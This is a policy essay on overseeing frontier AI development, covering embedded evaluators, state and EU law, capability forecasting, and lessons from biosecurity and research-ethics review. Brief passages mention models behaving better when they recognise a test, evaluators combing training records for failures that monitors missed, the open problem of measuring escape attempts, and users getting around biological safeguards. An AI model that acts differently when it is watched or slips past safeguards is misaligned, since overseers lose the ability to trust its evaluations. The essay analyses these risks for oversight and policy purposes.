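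A more awkward case involved a model close to a threshold. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but hadn't yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR saw the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

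METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and readers of the public report would not have known how close the decision was. The outside check worked in that METR could see the evidence and disagree in public. Still, two competent teams looked at the same data and described the result differently, which shows that applying a threshold leaves plenty of room for judgment.

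### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

METR could make this comparison because Anthropic gave it much more than a finished model. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators staff-like access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors.

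*Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood With Employee-Level Access* (Sizov, 2026) gives the terms at Anthropic. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) describe two of the OpenAI agreements, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the others.

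| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model design |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff have four months with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
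| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model from OpenAI's largest run of training by reward, with records of its behaviour and of what the monitors caught | Its own findings, with possible redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and selected tests of their behaviour | Its own report, with possible redactions and no results about internal-only models |
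| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Some findings. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these evaluators can block a training run or a release. Their main power is to tell the public what they found, or at least that the company stopped them from explaining it. Transluce can also take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its findings without redactions.

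OpenAI has more control over its evaluators' work than Anthropic has over METR's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether to grant any further access they ask for, although Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that.

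Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees often know what an evaluator has forgotten to ask. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

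Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's pilot because it is voluntary, but considers it a retreat from what Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised in September. That seems fair. Six weeks with a few models can produce useful findings about those models, but can't show how the company behaves the rest of the year.

Even when an evaluator has good access, outsiders may not be able to follow its reasoning. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just information in the set categories it described in October. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much is missing.

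Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about those redactions. In a letter of 4 December, the company's head for the UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the full report because the missing information could help other developers move faster (White, 2026). He accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's main finding, that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their earlier rate. Members of Parliament therefore know that the company and its evaluator agree on something important, but they don't know why the two agree.

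### What the law requires

In the United States, states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and give California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All covered companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The larger companies must also disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require them to use any.

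New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which would be a small expense for a company of that size.

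Illinois has gone further on outside checks. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that no other state had required this. Companies can't decide to stop these audits, as they can with voluntary evaluations, but a yearly audit, like a yearly committee review, may come too late for some models.

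The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, with some exceptions, such as when a new model is at least as safe as one already assessed.

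None of these four sets of rules requires a company to get approval before it trains a model. In the three American states, the company writes its own framework, and the authorities mainly check whether it published the framework, kept to it and reported what went wrong. The European Commission can also judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, and it can order a model off the market. On paper, though, China's committees have more power before training starts than the American authorities or the Commission.

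People who prefer regulators can answer that they want stronger laws than these. As White's letter mentions, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems improve their successors. Specialists would have to measure that speed and an authority would have to enforce the limit, and neither job requires an ethics committee.

### Access, tests and acceptable risk

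The weakest part of the alternative today is that evaluators work inside companies by invitation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, a comparison Gyges considers badly misleading. METR discloses connections that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

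METR partly meets the concern about independence. It is funded by donations, has a policy on conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain, although the companies give it free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need a company's fees to survive. It has also publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence more than once. But METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, which a bank can't ask to leave. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would have no legal right to stay.

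Evaluators' financial ties to developers may become a bigger problem as the field grows. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. A levy on developers, paid to a public body that chose the evaluators, would be one way to fund the work without developers hiring their own evaluators.

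Companies have good reasons to limit access. A leak of model weights or security research could cause harm, and attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. This argument for secrecy would be easier to accept if someone other than the company decided what should be kept secret.

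A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo and OpenAI have shown in joint work that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects what it does. This is one of the better arguments for embedding evaluators, because they can read records of training and internal use and look for bad behaviour when the model had no reason to suspect a test. METR's work at OpenAI includes searching the training run for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Even so, a model could behave badly only in a rare situation that nobody has recorded.

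In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" companies' safety claims because most are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra wants outside investigators to act more like scientists, looking for evidence and publishing as much as they can so that others can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Byrne, by contrast, received a redacted report. The claim that committees should simply defer to experts is also weaker for loss of control, because the experts don't yet agree on how to measure that risk.

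Better measurement would not eliminate value judgments. If evaluators estimated a one in a thousand chance that a model would escape its developer's control within a year, somebody would still have to decide whether to accept that risk. Cotra observes that a catastrophe could harm scientists outside the industry, who have much less to gain than company employees from faster development, and expects that including these scientists would lead to different standards. Supporters of committees make nearly the same argument for including lay members.

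Regulators could make this decision with more legitimacy than a company-appointed panel, because they answer to elected governments. The American state laws mostly leave it to the companies, which choose their own thresholds. A legislature could set the limit itself, or give a public body the job and require it to hear from people outside the industry. Whichever sets the limit would also have to specify what happens before training, when evaluators have no finished model to test and must rely on the company's plan and what they know about earlier models.

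## Whether capability and misuse can be judged from a research plan

Before training starts, an overseer has only the developer's plan and the record of earlier models. A good plan can show whether an experiment will be safely contained, but it gives reviewers little basis for predicting what the finished model will be able to do, and even less for predicting who might misuse it. Reviewers of dangerous biological research have had to make similar judgements for more than a decade, and their decisions are the closest thing to a test of whether a committee could do the same for AI.

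### What a written plan can show

Suppose a company wants to test a model's hacking skills on copies of real programs. Its plan can specify which computers the model will use, whether they connect to the internet, who will watch the test and how to stop it. An engineer can check the plan for gaps, then inspect the computers to see whether they match it. The inspection matters because a configuration error can make a test unsafe even when the plan is good, as happened in some of the 2026 cybersecurity tests.

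In biology, American institutions have separate biosafety committees to judge whether a laboratory's precautions suit the organisms in it. An IRB that approves a vaccine trial can therefore leave laboratory safety to people who know more about it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, wants to strengthen biosafety committees. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend its biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all biological hazards, and describes biosafety committees, IRBs and animal research committees as three pillars of oversight.

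Capability is harder to judge from a research plan. Sometimes the training data are enough, since a small model trained only on photographs of birds won't learn to hack into a bank. But developers of general-purpose models aim for broad ability, and a model that learns to repair software also learns much of what an attacker needs to know.

A research plan can name the project's partners, funders and intended customers, and state whether the developer will publish the model's weights. These facts help in assessing the risk of misuse, but they don't identify the people outside the project who will later misuse the model. Even records of what people have done with a model may not reveal their intent. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in September. Working scientists had got around the company's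 biological safeguards, including blocks on users in certain regions, but Anthropic did not claim that they meant any harm. A committee with only a research plan has little chance of establishing intent if a company with usage records can't.

### Predicting capabilities from scaling trends

Developers can forecast one property of a base model quite well. It is called loss, and it measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula:

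*L* = *e* + *a*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *b*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of learned numbers in the model, and *D* is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants. As the model and the data grow, the two fractions shrink and the loss falls towards *e*, the error that would remain however large the model became. A developer can therefore estimate the constants by training several cheap models, then predict the loss of an expensive one before paying to train it.

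A committee couldn't do much with that prediction, because you can't tell from a lower loss whether the model can break into a hospital's computers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that attempts to extend the formula to particular tasks have been much noisier and less reliable. Some abilities also appear suddenly as models grow. These are hard to predict because the smaller models all perform about equally badly, so there is no trend to extend.

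Counting only completed attacks can make steady improvement in a model's skill look like a sudden jump. Consider a hypothetical attack with ten steps, all of which the model must get right. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the attack about once in 1,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it will succeed in 11% of attempts, and at 95% it will succeed in 60%. A committee should therefore ask for results on the separate steps as well as on the whole task.

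Further training of a base model makes its capabilities even harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling* cites research showing that this training often draws out abilities the base model already had, so models that used similar amounts of computing can differ widely in performance. Two companies could submit almost identical plans for a base model and end up with very different products.

*Prescriptive Scaling* also cites more encouraging work in which, under controlled conditions, accuracy on particular tasks followed a simple trend as computing increased, and researchers could extend that trend reliably. A company that kept its data and methods fixed, and cared only about tasks it had already measured, might forecast its next model well. But frontier developers change their methods constantly, and a committee would worry most about abilities nobody had thought to measure.

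### How well experts predict

A committee could also ask experts what they expect. The best evidence on how accurate they would be comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

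According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists both expected language models to score much lower than they did on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The superforecasters were further off, so there is some value in asking people who know the field. But a committee that relied on the specialists would still have expected weaker models than it got, which is the more dangerous way to be wrong.

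A later panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), estimated when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems chosen in 2000. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In November 2026 mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list. This doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, but if the experts had spread that chance evenly over the 15 years, they would have given the first year only about 4%.

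Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement among the experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A committee that consulted only one specialist would hear about that person's uncertainty but might not learn that another specialist would have given a very different answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports similar disagreement. The median forecast for a hard programming test was low, yet a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on it by 2030.

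These forecasters had a harder job than a committee's advisers would, because they were predicting the whole field years ahead. An adviser might only have to predict one model's capabilities a few months ahead, starting from the developer's results for the previous model. Companies could include a forecast of dangerous capabilities in every plan, so that the committee could routinely compare forecasts with results. After a few models, it would know whose forecasts to trust.

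### Six-month reviews and monthly releases

If a committee can't tell from a plan what a model will do, it has to catch what it missed in follow-up reviews. In China a committee must normally review an approved project at least every 12 months, or every six months if it is on the high-risk list. Google can release several models in that time. In July 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported that the company was aiming to release models almost every month. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash came out in early September, three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash.

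The pace then increased. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing company Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A developer releasing one model a month would release six between half-yearly reviews and 12 between annual ones. At Google's autumn pace, it would release about 15 and 30. Those higher figures are an extreme case, because seven weeks is a short period and companies may bunch their releases.

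A count of releases is only a rough measure of how risk changes. Flash models are the smallest in Google's Gemini range, and a new one may be cheaper without being more dangerous. But the count leaves out versions that only employees use. Google's pace only suggests what a Chinese committee might face, since China's rules cover research and development within China.

Initial approval is slow too. A Chinese committee normally has 30 days to decide, and the expert panel for listed projects has another 30. If every version of a model needed both reviews, a developer working at Google's pace would often have replaced that version before the panel decided. If new versions didn't need review, the approval could soon refer to a model that nobody used any more.

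China's rules rely on the project leader to report changes in risk between scheduled reviews. An agreed trigger, such as a particular test result, would leave less to the leader's judgement. The scheduled reviews could then catch changes that the tests missed.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

Even good reviewers will raise many false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. In a hypothetical example, 100 projects apply for approval and two are dangerous. Reviewers reading the plans catch 70% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flag 10% of the 98 harmless ones. On average, they flag about 11 projects, of which only one or two are dangerous.

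If the committee refused every project it flagged, it would stop seven harmless projects for each dangerous one. It would also approve, on average, six dangerous projects in every 1,000 applications. If only the largest training runs needed review, and 20 out of 100 were dangerous, the same reviewers would flag 14 dangerous projects and eight harmless ones, so nearly two-thirds of their warnings would be right. Limiting review to a group of projects where danger is more common therefore makes each warning more reliable, as well as saving time.

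The benefit of a second review by experts depends on which projects the experts see. Suppose that, in the original example, they recognise 90% of dangerous projects and wrongly object to 10% of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Projects the experts read | Dangerous projects stopped (out of 2) | Harmless projects stopped (out of 98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee alone | 0 | 1.4 | 9.8 |
| Experts check the projects the committee flagged, and can clear them | 11.2 | 1.26 | 0.98 |
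| Experts check the projects the committee approved, and can stop them | 88.8 | 1.94 | 18.6 |

If the experts check only flagged projects, they remove nine out of ten false alarms, but they occasionally clear a dangerous project and never see the ones the committee missed. If they check approved projects instead, almost nothing dangerous gets through, but nearly twice as many harmless projects are stopped and the experts have eight times as much to read. China's expert re-examination takes the second approach, since it comes after the committee has approved a project. China keeps the workload down by sending only listed projects to the panel.

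The table probably overstates the benefit of expert review, because it assumes the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the committee's. If both groups read the same plan, both may miss whatever the plan leaves out. A second review adds more when the experts bring new evidence, such as tests of an earlier version of the model.

Nobody knows how often committees misjudge the danger of a project from its research plan. Measuring the share of dangerous projects a committee catches would require knowing which approved projects were dangerous, and many of those might never cause visible harm. Refused projects aren't carried out, so nobody learns whether they would have been safe. The record of biology's reviewers can therefore show how they decided and how often they disagreed, but not how often they were right.

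### The H5N1 flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States submitted papers on whether bird flu could start spreading through the air between mammals. Both teams had altered the H5N1 virus and tested it in ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu research. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed the papers before publication.

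In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out key details. According to Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, the board feared that terrorists could use the information and that publication would encourage more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely.

The board later changed its mind. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings, then revised both papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It questioned the authors, heard from flu experts, journal editors and security specialists, and received a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The members voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's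 paper after some revisions.

The board found that both teams had worked under rigorous safety conditions, with regular government inspections, and the minority recorded no objection. But the 18 members disagreed about what Fouchier's team had made, even though they were experienced, had read the same paper and could question its author. Most thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, while the minority thought that Fouchier's probably were.

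They also disagreed about misuse and whether the benefits justified the risk. The majority thought the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and worried that other countries would resent the United States for withholding them. The minority doubted that the findings would soon be of much use to existing surveillance, and thought someone could misuse Fouchier's findings in the near term. Better science might have settled the argument about the virus, but they would still have had to decide how much foreign resentment to accept for a safer publication.

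The board deserves some credit for the reversal, since it changed its advice after looking at new evidence. But its first recommendation lasted less than four months, even though it was based on finished papers rather than a plan. An ethics committee should not be more confident when judging a model that doesn't exist yet.

NSABB wanted future reviews to begin early in the research, because by the time it reviewed this work the viruses already existed and all that remained was to decide how much to publish. It also wanted a detailed analysis before anyone began an experiment that would change how an animal virus spreads or which species it infects. A biologist's plan can reveal such an aim, which gives reviewers a good reason to examine it closely. The plan for a general-purpose AI model may contain no comparable warning, because its makers may not be aiming for the dangerous ability.

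### American reviews after 2012

The US government issued a policy on dual-use biology in March 2012, just before the board's second vote, and added rules for research institutions in 2014. In 2017 the health department set up another review for work on pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Funding agencies had to refer any proposal that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen of this kind, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

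*Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from the health department's emergency preparedness agency, ASPR, lists only four projects. In 2018, the reviewers accepted two flu projects with changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. They rejected the high-risk parts of two other projects, referred in 2019 and 2024. The 2019 project went ahead without the rejected work, but the 2024 project, which consisted mainly of such work, received no funding.

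The refusals are good evidence that specialist reviewers can reject research that scientific reviewers have praised. The small number of cases is less reassuring, because it may mean either that few scientists wanted to do such work or that the funding agencies failed to refer some of it. GAO found gaps in the policy that could let high-risk research proceed without proper oversight. Under the "reasonably anticipated" standard, someone had to predict a project's result from its proposal, and the expert panel never saw a project if that person failed to foresee the result.

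Both accepted projects had passed scientific review in 2013, but a government pause on some pathogen research stopped their risky work in October 2014, and funding for that work was not available again until 2019. Outsiders would struggle to learn from such decisions because the health department still does not always publish important information about its risk reviews, according to a 2026 GAO report.

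In 2024 the government combined its rules into one policy, due to take effect in May 2025. The policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) wanted Congress to extend federal dual-use review to computational research and private companies.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, and told officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy. NIH suspended funding for such projects in June, according to GAO. In September the American magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines for new rules had passed and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky virus research. The replacement policy came on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after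 the order.

Under the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dangerous gain-of-function research can't receive federal money. Work that could potentially turn into it needs several checks:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project might qualify, and states the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five people with relevant expertise weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, they also write a full plan for reducing the risks.
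3. The agency sends the case to a single national review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable.
4. If the project gets its money, the institutional committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

If a project turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research after all, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The national body may also check up to a quarter of the projects that scientists declared harmless. With the invented numbers used earlier, experts who checked a quarter of the 89 approved projects would find a missed danger only about once in every seven rounds of 100 applications. The checks probably help mainly because scientists know someone may read their answers.

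This policy suits uncertain research better than a single approval because it requires scientists to keep reassessing their work and to halt it when the risk increases. It also gives a usable test for potential, which is whether people with relevant expertise would expect the dangerous outcome with more than a trivial likelihood. But the policy still depends first on the scientist's own prediction. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) also reports some specialists' concern that the policy goes too far and that its restrictions could leave the country less ready for an outbreak.

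The new system has no track record yet. The national body was due by mid-October 2026, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The funding suspension continues until the agencies issue their guidance and the review bodies exist.

The 2026 policy covers proposals to create or modify a dangerous organism designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless the project involves a country, institution or person on a list of security concerns. The White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

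There is a reasonable argument for requiring review only when laboratory work is planned. The Congressional Research Service points out that a design produced by an AI model may not work, and someone has to make and test it to find out. The argument is strongest when the scientists who design an organism also intend to make it, because they will need approval for the laboratory work. It is weaker for a model that anyone can use, because criminals won't seek federal funding or approval for their work.

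A separate policy of 5 November 2026 deals with part of that problem. Anyone who receives federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which check customers and the sequences they order. These duties apply to suppliers and customers, not necessarily to AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that federal policy also generally does not cover private research, apart from rules on listed pathogens and toxins. The 2026 policy strongly encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar checks, but most frontier AI companies would not have to do so even if their work counted as biology.

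### Germany's committees for security-relevant research

Germany has a much wider network of committees for judging misuse, covering every subject. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, counted at least 122 committees advising more than 300 research institutions. The committees consider research that people could misuse to harm life, freedom, the environment or other protected interests. Research is "of concern" if someone could misuse it directly and the damage could be significant.

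The committees discussed at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023 and gave outright negative opinions on nine of them, or about 7%. The true number of cases is probably much higher, because many institutions did not answer the surveys. For 2022 and 2023, 11 committees reported 30 projects. They approved at least seven without conditions and 11 with conditions, and advised entirely against two. Each inquiry took between one week and three months.

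These committees mostly advise, and individual researchers remain responsible for deciding whether to proceed. The officials who act as contacts for this work estimated that, on average, fewer than half of the people at their institutions knew about their committee. This is a serious weakness because the system depends on researchers coming forward.

The negative opinions from 2022 and 2023 were about partners and purposes. One committee opposed an energy project that it considered an arms collaboration. Another objected to a project whose Chinese partners were known to work with China's military. A third partly discouraged developing simulation software because a partner company had close military ties. A committee can identify all of these problems from a research plan, since the plan has to name the partners. Judging them took much less guesswork than predicting what a new technology could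 do.

AI hardly appears in the record. Only two of the 30 projects in 2022 and 2023 were identified as computer science, though half had no stated subject and may include a few AI projects. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert describe no decision about a frontier model. The appendix gives an example of AI that finds software flaws, which could help both defenders and criminals, but it doesn't report any committee's decision on such a project.

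German institutions have also given existing ethics committees a wider remit. More than a third of the institutions with access to a review body rely on a general ethics committee for this work. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert found that traditional committees' application forms still focused mainly on the welfare of research participants after their remit had grown to include misuse, so the new mandate did not by itself change the committees' habits. The University of Mannheim has a more practical arrangement, in which its ethics committee adds two members with relevant expertise for security cases.

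The German Research Foundation and the national academy of sciences, which jointly support the network, believe that law can control research risks only to a limited extent because scientists can rarely predict results and their uses with certainty. They conclude that researchers should largely regulate themselves. The same uncertainty could equally justify giving someone the power to stop a project when the results turn out worse than expected, a power that an advisory committee doesn't have.

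For certain experiments on pathogens that might cause a pandemic, some German committees require scientists to bring any risky results back for another assessment before publishing them. An AI committee could likewise approve training only up to an agreed test, well before release, and decide on the next stage after seeing the result.

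## How well ethics committees have caught harmful research

Ethics committees have reviewed studies of people for half a century, so there is plenty of evidence about how they fail. Some researchers forged approvals or lied in their applications. In other cases, a committee decided that a project was outside its remit, or gave sensible advice but never checked whether anyone had followed it. Successes are harder to find, partly because the news rarely covers studies that a committee has stopped.

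### Forged papers and a fictitious device

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. He had an approval form that appeared to come from the ethics committee of a private hospital in the city. The hospital said that its committee had never met to discuss the project and that someone had probably forged the signatures.

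Investigators from Guangdong province concluded in January 2019 that He Jiankui's ethics papers were fake. They also found that he had recruited eight couples and, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, had arranged for other people to take the volunteers' blood tests. In December 2019, after a third child with edited genes had been born, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally.

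No real committee seems to have reviewed this project, so none misjudged it. A phone call to the hospital would probably have shown that the form was fake. Some scientists abroad knew about the plans and tried to talk the researcher out of them, but did not make their concerns public.

China's leaders responded by approving a national science and technology ethics committee in 2019. Since March 2021 it has been a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. The 2023 Measures added expert re-examination and registration. Someone who copied He Jiankui today would have to forge two decisions and hope that nobody checked the register. These reforms help less when a researcher tells nobody about a project. A large training run would be harder to hide than a few embryos because it needs thousands of chips, but a short round of further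 training might not be.

Undercover investigators from GAO, the US congressional auditor, tested whether institutional review boards (IRBs) could spot a false application. They invented a medical company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery, forged the researcher's CV and medical licence, and sent their plan to three commercial IRBs. The plan was vague in places, and the device resembled several that regulators give as examples of significant risk. Kutz (2009) reported the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*.

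Investigators falsely told one board that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared their device for sale. Nobody checked the agency's public database or asked to see the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan. The board's members recorded that the device was "probably very safe", and they approved the study by seven votes to none after asking for a simpler consent form.

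The other two boards did much better. One asked for the animal results, and the other had questions about the surgery. Their comments were so thorough that the investigators gave up. One board member called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But neither board questioned the CV or the licence, or noticed that the plan's author didn't exist.

The investigators chose boards with light paperwork, so one approval out of three can't be used to estimate how often IRBs fail. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the board that approved the study, because Kutz mentions the false claim about FDA clearance only in connection with that board. Still, its members could have disproved the claim with a quick search.

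The investigators also set up a fake IRB, with a mailbox for an address and advertisements that promised fast approval. A real company sent it a plan for a new site in a trial involving invasive surgery. The health department listed the fake board in its public directory. The department had three employees to handle about 300 registrations and 300 related applications a month, and they did not check whether the information they received was true.

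*IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) identifies the board that approved the device as Coast IRB in Colorado. After the FDA found several violations, Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to halt recruitment for existing ones. By late April 2009 it was closing. The punishment was severe, but it took an undercover operation to find the problem. An outside body that reviewed AI projects for a fee would have the same commercial reason to be quick and agreeable.

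### Projects outside the committee's remit

In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some of them fewer cheerful posts from their friends and others fewer gloomy ones. People who saw fewer cheerful posts used fewer positive words and more negative ones in their own posts, and the opposite happened in the other group. The effects were tiny. Facebook had not asked these people whether they wanted to take part, and relied on the data policy they had accepted when they joined.

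The results of Facebook's experiment appeared in the journal PNAS in June 2014 and caused an outcry. One author was a professor at Cornell University, but Cornell's IRB had concluded that it did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment itself and the professor had seen only the results. PNAS published a note of concern about consent, but acknowledged that a private company had no duty to follow the Common Rule. In October 2014 Facebook announced closer internal review of its research.

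Cornell's ethics board decided that it didn't need to review Facebook's 2012 experiment on users' emotions, because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researchers had access only to the results. The board probably applied its rules correctly, but as a result, an experiment on almost 700,000 people got less outside scrutiny than many student projects do. An AI company could divide the work in the same way, by training and testing a model itself and sending only the results to a university partner.

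In August 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that much of the internet runs on. They wanted to see whether the maintainers would notice the flaw, and planned to point it out before anyone added the code to Linux. They did not ask the university's IRB beforehand because they did not think they were studying people. When critics objected later that year, the researchers went to the board, which decided that the project was not human research.

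The maintainers disagreed. In April 2021 one of the most senior received more poor code from the university, suspected another experiment and banned the university's contributions. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. Linux developers rechecked 435 earlier contributions from the university and found that most were sound. They also reported that maintainers had caught or ignored all the invalid code in the experiment. The damage was therefore mostly wasted time and lost trust.

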